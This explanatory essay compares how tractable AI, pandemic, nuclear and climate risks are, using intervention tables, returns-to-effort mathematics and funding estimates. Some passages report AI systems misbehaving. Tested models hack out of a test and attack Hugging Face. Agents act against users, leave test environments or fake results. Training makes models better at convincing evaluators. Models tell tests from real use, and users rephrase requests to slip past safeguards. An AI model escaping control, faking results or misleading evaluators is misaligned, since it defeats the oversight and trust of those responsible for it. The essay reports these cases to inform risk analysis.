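# Is AI risk easier or harder to reduce than pandemic, nuclear and climate risk?

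## The four risks and the interventions available against them

Governments and researchers often discuss nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together because each might cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least millions of people. These risks probably differ a good deal in how easy they are to reduce. Philanthropists choosing between such problems call this tractability, and one way to define it precisely is as the fraction of a risk that would disappear if the resources devoted to it doubled. That fraction depends on exactly what people fear in each case and what tools they already have.

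AI is a recent addition to the list. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. They include the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some people from the older fields also signed, among them Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but none from Meta did, according to the forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*.

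The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which is stronger than the statement itself. Either way, the signatories were comparing how much the risks matter, so someone could agree with them and still think AI risk is very hard, or fairly easy, to reduce.

### What people fear, and whether it has happened

The main nuclear risk is a war in which states fire many warheads at each other. Blast and fire would kill millions, and smoke that dimmed the sun might starve many more, though researchers disagree about how many. Governments would cause such a war, either deliberately or by misreading a crisis. Nine states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).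 Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in May 2025. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

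Pandemics can be natural or engineered. A natural pandemic usually starts when a virus passes from animals to people, as has happened many times. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the death toll of COVID-19 at more than 20 million in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, and expects a major pandemic every few decades. An engineered pandemic would start when a terrorist group or state deliberately released a pathogen that had been altered or built, or a laboratory released one by accident. Nobody has shown that such a pathogen ever caused a pandemic, although the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. Some of the ingredients can be bought. In 2006 the *Guardian* newspaper ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post. A study that Todd cites estimated that smallpox, once assembled and passed to ten people, could infect up to 2.2 million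 within 180 days if the authorities responded slowly.

Billions of people cause climate change by burning fuel and clearing land, and the world has already warmed by between 1 and 1.5°C. Todd, drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN body that reviews climate science), gives 2–3°C of warming as the most likely outcome, with floods, famines, fires and droughts that would hurt the poorest people most. The panel's worst scenarios reach about 6°C. Deaths would accumulate over decades rather than in a single event, but the total could pass the threshold of millions. Todd finds nothing in the panel's report to suggest that civilisation would end. He calls climate change the lesser danger, though his organisation steers people towards other problems, which may influence his judgement.

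The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the emerging risks from AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Lost jobs, fraud and unreliable medical advice are real harms, but they are a separate subject from catastrophe. For the comparison with nuclear war, AI risk means misuse, loss of control and races between developers.

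Misuse means that a person, group or government deliberately uses AI to do great harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. AI is a dual-use technology, so a system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also includes the possibility of a small group using AI to seize and keep power.

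Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It becomes more likely if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system must be able to undermine oversight, tend to use that ability, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computers. Experts disagree sharply about whether all three conditions will ever be met at once. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result. Others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

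No AI catastrophe has happened, and Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Later events have weakened that judgement. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reported that in July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ended without killing anyone, so it falls well short of the definition above. The research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) worked against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

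A race between developers is better understood as a cause of disasters than as a separate disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe how competition pushes companies to put speed ahead of safeguards or give AI systems wider permissions than they otherwise would. Rivalry between states over AI could also trigger a nuclear crisis. Todd imagines a government threatening a pre-emptive attack because it believes a rival is about to pull permanently ahead in AI.

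The four risks overlap, which complicates any comparison. Bengio and colleagues give contact tracing, quarantine, vaccine stockpiles and the screening of DNA orders as examples of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and all of these also protect against pandemics. Counting DNA screening under only one of these risks understates the options for reducing the other.

### A scale of maturity

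An intervention is any action meant to reduce a risk, such as a treaty, law, technology or research programme. The table below sorts the main ones into four grades. "Measured" interventions are in use and have a measured effect. "Disputed" ones are in use, but experts disagree about their effect or nobody has measured it well enough to settle the matter. Interventions in "small trials" have been tested on a limited scale, and "proposed" ones exist only as plans.

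A measured effect here means an effect on what the intervention acts on directly, such as warheads, infections or emissions. Nobody can observe the probability of a nuclear war, so no intervention has a measured effect on it.

| Risk | Intervention | How it would reduce the risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Treaty limits on warheads | Fewer weapons available for use | Measured, but lapsed in February 2026 |
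| | Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections | Fewer states with weapons | Disputed |
| | Deterrence | Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike | Disputed |
| | Taking the remaining missiles off high alert | More time to recognise a false alarm | Proposed |
| Pandemics | Vaccines | Immunity in the population | Measured |
| | Masks and other protective equipment | Less transmission; essential workers stay at work | Disputed |
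| | Screening of DNA orders | Harder access to dangerous sequences | Disputed |
| | Bioweapons ban and laboratory oversight | Fewer deliberate or accidental releases | Disputed |
| | Sequencing waste water for unknown pathogens | Earlier warning | Small trials |
| | Far-UVC light | Ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin kills airborne germs | Small trials |
| Climate change | Solar power and batteries | Replacement of fossil fuels | Measured |
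| | Carbon taxes and permit markets | A price on emissions | Measured |
| | Treaties with national pledges | Coordinated cuts | Disputed |
| | Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air | Less warming from past emissions | Small trials |
| | Reflecting sunlight back into space | Direct cooling | Proposed |
| Advanced AI | Alignment training | Systems that pursue what people intend | Disputed |
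| | Model evaluations | Discovery of dangerous abilities before release | Disputed |
| | Safeguards against misuse | Refusal and filtering of harmful requests | Disputed |
| | Company safety frameworks | Precautions fixed in advance for more capable models | Disputed |
| | AI control | Monitoring and restrictions that hold even if a system is misaligned | Small trials |
| | Independent investigation of incidents | Outside experts find the cause of a failure | Small trials |
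| | Binding limits on AI development | More time for safety work; less racing | Proposed |

Warhead limits have the best evidence of any nuclear intervention because the parties could count warheads and missiles and check each other's figures. Checking that parties keep to an agreement is called verification. Limits that work can still lapse. New START, the last treaty that capped the Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The world's total inventory of warheads has mostly shrunk since the cold war, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number in military stockpiles for potential use grew by roughly 130 during 2025.

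Interventions against pandemics fall all along the scale except at the bottom. Vaccines have the strongest record, including the eradication of smallpox, but developers need to know the pathogen before they can make one, so Todd's plan for a new pandemic starts before then. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in waste water and flag anything growing exponentially. Governments would then hand out protective equipment from stockpiles, and ultraviolet lights would clean the air in buildings. If these measures together brought the average number of people each patient infects below one, the outbreak would shrink, and mRNA vaccines could follow to keep it from returning. Todd calls the problem unusually solvable, and the arithmetic of transmission supports him, but nobody has tried the whole plan, and several of its parts have had only small trials.

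Efforts to reduce climate risk have had the most tangible successes. Emissions have fallen significantly in most rich countries, and solar power, which once needed subsidies, is now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places.

The AI rows differ from the others in that none reaches the top grade. Alignment training is the closest thing the field has to a standard tool. Developers adjust a model's internal settings to make behaviour they approve of more likely. They can reward only the behaviour they see, which leaves room for two kinds of error. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making more of the answers right. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. Alignment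 training clearly makes current chatbots more useful and better behaved, but whether it lowers the chance of a loss of control is disputed.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves before release, have a related weakness, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards have become harder, although users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. Todd thinks safeguards are quite easy to trick. Of the tools for reducing AI risk, safeguards are perhaps the closest to having a measured effect, because testers can at least count how often an attack succeeds.

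AI control aims to limit the damage from a system that may be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues call the field nascent. After the July attack, researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR wants companies to routinely open their worst incidents to independent investigators. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face attack, so the table lists independent investigation under small trials.

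Limits on AI development remain at the bottom of the scale. One version would cap compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI systems, and verifying the cap would involve inspecting data centres. Amodei has published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with five elements he wants in legislation, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of evaluators embedded in the company. These are proposals and voluntary steps, and governments have little to build on so far. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises an expert panel's view that AI governance is fragmented and that states agree on little about its direction.

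The table shows more proven tools for the older risks, but those risks may not be easier to reduce further. Proven tools are evidence of what past effort achieved, while tractability is how much the next doubling of effort would achieve. People in a mature field may already have made the easiest gains. Vaccinators cannot eradicate smallpox a second time, and the warheads that Russia and the United States have been dismantling were already retired. A young field might still have easy gains ahead of it, or it might have neither proven tools nor easy gains if nobody yet knows a method that works. We cannot tell from the table alone which of these describes AI.

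## Tractability as risk removed per doubling of resources

The definition of tractability as the share of a risk that doubled resources would remove comes from a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

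The good done by extra resources depends on the problem's scale, its solvability (another word for tractability) and its neglectedness, which is high when few people work on the problem and little money goes to it. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on a risk, and doubling that would remove 5% of the risk. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it would remove roughly 0.05% of the risk. If ending the whole risk were worth $1 trillion, the extra million would do about $500 million of good.

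When scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, two of the quantities cancel and leave only good done per extra dollar. People split that quantity up because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A funder can find out roughly what the world spends on a risk, and can at least argue about what doubling that would achieve. The forum essay *Against neglectedness* treats the cancellation as a fatal flaw, since one could just as well multiply and divide by any unrelated number. Its complaint about division by zero is harder to answer. Any spending on a problem that nobody works on is an infinite percentage increase, so the measure breaks down for wholly neglected problems.

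80,000 Hours scores solvability from 0 to 8. A score of 0 means that doubling direct effort would solve 0.01% of the remaining problem, and every two points multiply that share by ten, so 4 means 1%, 6 means 10% and 8 means all of it. The scores measure expected progress, so a project with a 10% chance of ending a risk altogether scores the same as one certain to remove a tenth of it. Solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires a prediction, and the scores are mostly judgement calls when a problem needs new techniques.

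### Why each doubling might achieve about as much as the last

Doubling is a useful unit only if each doubling achieves about as much as the last, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. The main argument for expecting this pattern comes from Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) and several companion essays, Cotton-Barratt worked out what effort on a problem is likely to achieve when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

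Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a single threshold of difficulty. Spending less than the threshold achieves nothing, and spending that much solves the problem completely. He has in mind one-off problems, such as proving a theorem or changing a policy, where people cannot guess the threshold even to within a factor of ten. With that much ignorance, he argues, it is reasonable to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the threshold is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Let x be the smallest total at which a solution is plausible and y the largest total that could be necessary. For any total z between them, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

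chance of success by the time z is spent = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z always adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator, so every doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x).

Suppose solving a problem might cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The range covers a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. Each doubling of spending within the range therefore adds 0.69/6.9, or ten percentage points, to the chance of solving the problem.

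| Total spent | Cost of the latest doubling | Chance of having solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $40 million | $20 million | 20% |
| $80 million | $40 million | 30% |
| $1.28 billion | $640 million | 70% |
| $5.12 billion | $2.56 billion | 90% |

The bottom row costs 256 times as much as the top one for the same ten points, which is why a dollar usually achieves more on a neglected problem. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the even spread is never exactly right, but in his example it stays within about a factor of two of a more realistic curve over the middle of the range.

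Most of the work on the four risks consists of many problems. Cotton-Barratt shows that a field can have roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones are not systematically more valuable. Each tenfold range of difficulty then holds about as many problems, and as much benefit, as the one below it, but takes ten times as much work to solve. In his simulation of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of an extra unit of work by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under exactly logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, so the approximation improves as the range of difficulty widens.

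Cotton-Barratt points out that American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, which is consistent with logarithmic returns. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, in which the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under a square-root law, each doubling of contributors adds about 40% more first-rate contributors than the previous doubling did. If AI safety is still a new field in this sense, its next doubling could achieve more than its last, though a count of good researchers is only a rough proxy for progress.

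### Why tractability might not vary much between problems

80,000 Hours' scale allows a ten-thousandfold difference in solvability, but many people who use the framework argue that the real range is closer to a hundredfold. Their baseline is a problem for which one doubling of resources solves 10%. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. Few problems that humanity can solve at all are that hard. With 1,000 times today's effort, for example, people would probably have much better than a 10% chance of founding a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, but such opportunities are rare because someone has usually taken them already. So one doubling should solve between 1% and 100% of most problems.

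Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from his formula. He measures tractability as p / ln(y/z), where z is the total spent so far and p is the probability of success by the time the total reaches y. If a problem has an even chance of being solved by the time total effort reaches 100 times today's, the next doubling has about a 7.5% chance of solving it. If the even chance comes only at a million times today's effort, the figure is still 2.5%. A ten-thousandfold difference in the work required changes tractability only threefold, because tractability depends on the logarithm of y/z.

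If this is right, differences in tractability will seldom decide which risk deserves money. 80,000 Hours treats two problems as a close call if their total scores differ by three points or fewer, which is up to about a thirtyfold difference. A tenfold gap in tractability would still matter to someone who only wants to know which risk is easier to reduce.

The argument depends on returns being logarithmic, and it can fail in three ways. Returns may follow another curve, as when workers clear a heap of rubbish and every lorry-load takes the same resources. A problem may be impossible to solve even in principle, like building a perpetual motion machine. Or nobody may know how to approach the problem. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation or antigravity, though both would be valuable, because they had no way to begin.

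### Alignment, a treaty, a stockpile and emissions cuts

The worry about AI alignment is that nobody has a plan for solving it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, have said that they see no promising approach to the core of the problem. Others would answer that developers already train, test and monitor their models, and that each failure they find gives them something specific to fix. Both could be right if current methods work on today's systems but fail on systems much more capable than people.

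Doubt about whether a plan exists lowers tractability by a large factor only if the doubt is very strong. Suppose each doubling would remove 10% of the risk if current research is on a workable path, and nothing if it is not. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should expect 5% per doubling. An expectation of 1% would require 90% confidence that the work is futile, and 0.1% would require 99%. Few people can claim that much confidence about a young field, so I'd guess alignment belongs inside the hundredfold range, probably towards the lower end. This estimate leaves out work that increases the risk, which could make the figure negative.

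Alignment may also be all-or-nothing. The forum writer finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, compares such problems to a proof, where completing 99 steps out of 100 is worth far less than completing them all. If a solution has to arrive before dangerous systems do, extra work helps only if it brings the total to the amount needed in time. Under the even spread, doubling the effort made before the deadline raises the chance of success by ten points if guesses about the difficulty span three orders of magnitude, and by five if they span six. finm concludes that people who join the effort should expect that they probably won't make the difference, but may still find it worth doing. Cotton-Barratt replied that single best guesses can also make people too pessimistic, since someone who expects alignment to fail even with extra effort may be ignoring the chance that it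 is easier than they think.

A nuclear treaty departs from the logarithmic curve in another way. Negotiators have a plan, since the limits and inspections in the New START treaty could serve as a template. But governments either sign or they don't, so each doubling of the number of negotiators would not remove a similar amount of risk. Campaigning for a treaty does look like a problem of unknown difficulty, and Cotton-Barratt mentions political lobbying as a possible example. In his model, though, enough effort always succeeds, whereas a president who does not want limits can refuse however much anyone spends.

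Cotton-Barratt distinguishes one-off problems from known tasks that people repeat many times and whose cost they can estimate fairly well. Stockpiling an existing vaccine is a task of the second kind. A government with doses for 5% of its population protects another 5% by doubling its stock, while one with doses for 40% protects another 40%. Tractability per doubling is therefore eight times as high for the larger stockpile, even though each dose costs the same. Cost per dose is the better measure here, at least until coverage is high enough to stop the disease from spreading. Developing a vaccine against an unidentified pathogen is a research problem, and the logarithmic curve is a better guide to it.

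Emissions cuts fit logarithmic returns best of the four. They consist of many separate changes, from ones that save money to very expensive ones, and people tend to make the cheap ones first. But falling costs work against these diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that the cost of making a product tends to drop by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, so buyers of early solar panels made later cuts cheaper for everyone. The measure also doesn't account for people working against each other. *Against neglectedness* points out that some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it. If both groups doubled their budgets, more resources would go to climate change, but the climate might not benefit at all.

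### Where the measure goes wrong

A problem's tractability depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health, and that a motivated analyst could exploit this. Suppose some extra spending on screening DNA orders would remove 10% of the risk from engineered pandemics, which make up half of all pandemic risk. The same spending would then remove only 5% of pandemic risk as a whole. The full formula corrects for this because the broader problem has twice the scale, but a comparison of tractability alone does not.

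The hundredfold rule can also be exploited in the opposite way, by defining a problem too broadly. Suppose a programme to vaccinate 100 people adds to its goals another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The scale of the problem grows about a thousandfold. Anyone who assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a hundredfold will now rate the programme at least ten times as highly, although it still vaccinates the same 100 people. The rating of AI risk can be inflated in the same way, because defining it to include everything that might go wrong after advanced AI arrives adds a great deal of scale but very little that anyone can do today.

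Since AI risk overlaps with nuclear and biological risk, analysts can also count the same gain twice. Suppose engineered pandemics pose a 1% risk of catastrophe, AI would play a part in half of that risk, and screening removes a tenth of the risk whether or not AI is involved. A biosecurity analyst credits screening with 0.1 percentage points, and an AI analyst credits it with 0.05. The sum is 0.15 points, but the true reduction is 0.1. Analysts can avoid this mistake by assigning the shared part to only one risk or by treating it as a separate problem. In both cases, they have to count the spending on screening wherever they count its benefit.

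The choice of which resources to double matters just as much. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people trying to solve the problem, and lowers the solvability score where others do much of the useful work for their own reasons. AI companies do some of this indirect work when they make products more reliable for their customers, as do solar panel manufacturers. If direct effort is a tenth of all the useful work on a risk, doubling it increases the useful work by only 10%, which is about a seventh of a doubling. A risk that falls by 10% per doubling of all useful work would then fall by about 1.4% per doubling of direct effort. Two analysts who agree on the facts about climate change could therefore report tractabilities seven times apart if one doubles direct effort and the other doubles all useful work.

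The curve doesn't hold for problems with large fixed costs. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, going from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Neither of the smaller sums could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Cotton-Barratt's model allows for this. If a solution requires a predictable task that takes 1,000 units of resources as well as a discovery of unknown difficulty, the total needed can't be below 1,000, and the likely totals may be concentrated just above it. Small early sums can still help by attracting larger ones, although with COVID-19 the large sums were coming anyway.

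Past failure is evidence that a problem is difficult, but how much it should lower hopes for the next doubling depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose $100 million has been spent without success on the earlier problem, which might cost between $10 million and $10 billion to solve. Costs up to $100 million are now ruled out and the remaining probability covers a hundredfold range, so the next doubling has a 15% chance of success, up from 10%. Each extra dollar still adds less to the chance of success than it did at the start, because that doubling costs $100 million. The chance per doubling rose only because $10 billion was assumed to be certain to be enough.

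Someone without that certainty would be more pessimistic. Suppose they started out thinking the problem was equally likely to be easy, with a 30% chance of success at each doubling, or hard, with a 1% chance. They would give the first doubling about a 15% chance of success. If the field then doubled five times, growing thirty-two-fold, without solving its central problem, they should put the probability that the problem is easy at only 15%, and the chance of success at the next doubling at about 5%. Whether this applies to alignment depends on how much past work was aimed at the hard part, and on whether partial successes with today's models count as progress towards it.

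The three factors can also mislead when they depend on one another. finm imagines a box that is equally likely to hold a practically impossible puzzle worth $1,000 or a trivially easy one worth $1. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about one half) gives an expected reward of about $250, but the true figure is under $1.

AI risk could have the same structure, since a world in which advanced systems are very dangerous may also be one in which they are hard to align. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the risk of catastrophe is 40% and a doubling of safety work removes 1% of that risk. In the other, the risk is 2% and a doubling removes 20% of it. Multiplying the average risk (21%) by the average tractability (10.5%) gives a reduction of 2.2 percentage points, but a doubling removes only 0.4 points in either world. Averaging optimistic and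 pessimistic views of tractability would therefore overstate the benefit more than fivefold, because tractability is high only where the risk is low.

### When a harder problem deserves more people

People who think a risk is very hard to reduce often conclude that more people should work on it, though low tractability can look like a reason to give up. Imagine an optimist who believes that 100 more researchers would end some risk, each removing 1% of it, and a pessimist who believes that it would take 10,000, each removing 0.01%. On the optimist's view, the next researcher is 100 times as useful. Yet if the risk is grave enough to justify 10,000 careers, the pessimist will want 100 times as many people working on it, because the 101st researcher would still be nearly as useful as the first. On the optimist's view, that researcher would have nothing left to do.

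A person choosing where to work today should still prefer the easier kind of problem the optimist describes, as long as it remains neglected. If hundreds of others are about to take it up, they will probably solve it anyway, and the harder problem will still need people in ten years.

Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard can argue for a much larger research programme if they expect the work to add up to a solution eventually. If they instead expect returns to stay logarithmic indefinitely, with each doubling of resources removing the same small share of the risk, the same belief supports a smaller programme. For logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt derives the best total investment for a single funder as kB/i, where k is tractability, B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and i is the interest rate. Halving tractability therefore halves the amount worth spending.

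## Money, people and the capacity to use more of them

Doubling the work on a risk costs as much as people already spend on it, so the estimated cost depends heavily on whose spending an analyst counts. Philanthropic money is the easiest to trace because many foundations publish their grants. Governments and companies spend more in most of these fields, but much of that money also serves other purposes.

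### What a doubling costs in AI safety

The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to an estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the grant-making platform keeps up to date, gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave $409 million of that. The list's figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion.

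Some of the money listed for 2026 may never be granted. The list puts the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million, but the foundation has said only that it was finalising about $130 million of grants, which it has not published. The figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a hiring page that no longer exists. The AI safety total listed for a third funder, Macroscopic, includes some giving to animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation is counted at $130 million and the other two at their 2025 levels, the sum falls to about $1.5 billion. Some funders also pass money to each other, so the list counts a little of it twice.

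Even the lower sum is more than two and a half times the 2025 figure, but the field's activity won't have grown that fast, because the money is mostly commitments, many of which cover several years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists, for example, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

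The field's funding doubled about six times from 2017 to 2025, and will double at least once more in 2026. In the earlier example, the chance that the next doubling would succeed fell to about 5% after five failures, and would fall to about 3% after seven. But the money from the most recent doubling has hardly reached researchers, so it is too early to count that doubling as a failure.

AI companies also employ safety staff. Roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These figures come from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), as reported in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The column compares the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error. The total is rough because the companies may not mean the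 same thing by safety work.

If each of these people costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the companies spend about $370 million a year. Including that spending would raise the cost of a doubling in 2026 by about a fifth or a quarter, or by more than half if each person costs $3 million. Company spending on safety is still small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to Todd, investors put into building more powerful AI each year.

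Governments have become funders as well. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, when countries began to set up national AI safety institutes. Governments would have to spend more than $1.5 billion in 2026 to still be ahead of philanthropy, which seems unlikely. The paper also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, but only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, although scientists give the subject a great deal of attention. AI companies presumably pay for much of that research themselves, so counting only grants can miss most of the work.

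### What a doubling costs in the older fields

Todd estimates that philanthropists spend $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention. He thinks all spending aimed at the worst pandemics, including government money, is probably less than $10 billion. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in the first months of 2026.

Governments, by contrast, have cut back. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services said it was winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. That is more than three times what Coefficient had committed to biosecurity in 2026 as of September, and mRNA vaccines are the last step in Todd's pandemic plan. In January 2026 the United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO), whose members had already approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a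 fifth below the first proposal. Total spending on biosecurity can therefore fall even in a year when a philanthropist doubles private spending.

Nuclear policy has much less private money, some tens of millions of dollars a year. It had more before the MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago philanthropy and the field's largest private funder, left. MacArthur had supplied close to half of the private money, so the other funders would have had to roughly double their giving to replace it. It announced its exit in 2021 and made its last grants over the next couple of years. Such grants mostly pay salaries, so organisations that lost them had to find other funders, cut posts or move people to other subjects. Arms control specialists who change careers may not return when funding recovers. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions a private Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund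 and four nuclear grant-makers going into 2026, alongside six for AI.

AI safety could suffer the same kind of loss. Coefficient supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money on Manifund's list in 2025 and will supply more than half in 2026. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main round this year. The field therefore depends on him more than Coefficient's share suggests.

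Governments spend far more than foundations on nuclear risk. The US National Nuclear Security Administration alone has a budget of more than $2 billion a year for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Some of that pays for disposing of America's own nuclear material, which has little to do with preventing a war.

Climate change receives the most money by a wide margin. Todd puts climate philanthropy at $6–10 billion a year as of 2024, government grants at tens of billions in the United States alone, and all climate finance worldwide at about $1.6 trillion. Most of that total is investment in things like power stations and railways, and much of that investment would happen anyway for commercial reasons.

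The table shows the cost of doubling a field's annual spending under each way of counting, and how many doublings an extra $1 billion a year would buy. For a field that spends S billion dollars a year, that is log₂(1 + 1/S) doublings.

| Field | What counts as spending | Price of a doubling, per year | Doublings from an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Philanthropy, 2025 | $0.57 billion | 1.5 |
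| | Philanthropy, 2026 | $1.5–1.85 billion | 0.6–0.7 |
| | Philanthropy in 2026 and company safety staff at $1 million each | $1.9–2.2 billion | 0.5–0.6 |
| Pandemics | Philanthropy | $1 billion | 1 |
| | All spending on the worst pandemics | Under $10 billion | At least 0.14 |
| Nuclear war | Philanthropy | Tens of millions of dollars | More than 3 |
| | Philanthropy and US non-proliferation programmes | Over $2 billion | Under 0.6 |
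| Climate change | Philanthropy | $6–10 billion | 0.14–0.22 |
| | All climate finance | $1,600 billion | 0.0009 |

Two years ago AI safety was one of the cheapest of these fields to double in size. A billion dollars would now double it less than half as many times as in 2025, and slightly fewer times than it would double pandemic philanthropy.

The choice of what to count matters most for climate. Doubling climate philanthropy would raise total climate finance by about half a percent, which is less than a hundredth of a doubling. If doubling all climate finance removed 10% of the risk, and philanthropic dollars worked no better than others, doubling philanthropy would remove about 0.07%. Philanthropy may well fund campaigns and research that redirect other people's money, but for doubling it to achieve as much as doubling all climate finance, each philanthropic dollar would have to achieve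 as much as about 200 others.

The nuclear row is misleading for a different reason. Nobody could usefully spend an extra billion dollars on nuclear think tanks next year, because there aren't enough organisations or specialists. A funder learns little from the number of doublings that money could buy unless the field can absorb it.

### How many people there are

80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. 80,000 Hours suspects the true number is a few thousand, because the analysis covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The analysis included only about 100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Replacing that figure with Olson's 373 would bring the total to nearly 1,400.

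Single organisations in other fields are larger than that. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000–4,000 employees, and the WHO has more than 8,000. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that Britain had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023. Few of these people work only on preventing a catastrophe. A health official who plans for influenza also deals with measles, and a heat pump installer may never think about climate policy. Money is therefore a better basis than headcount for comparing the four fields.

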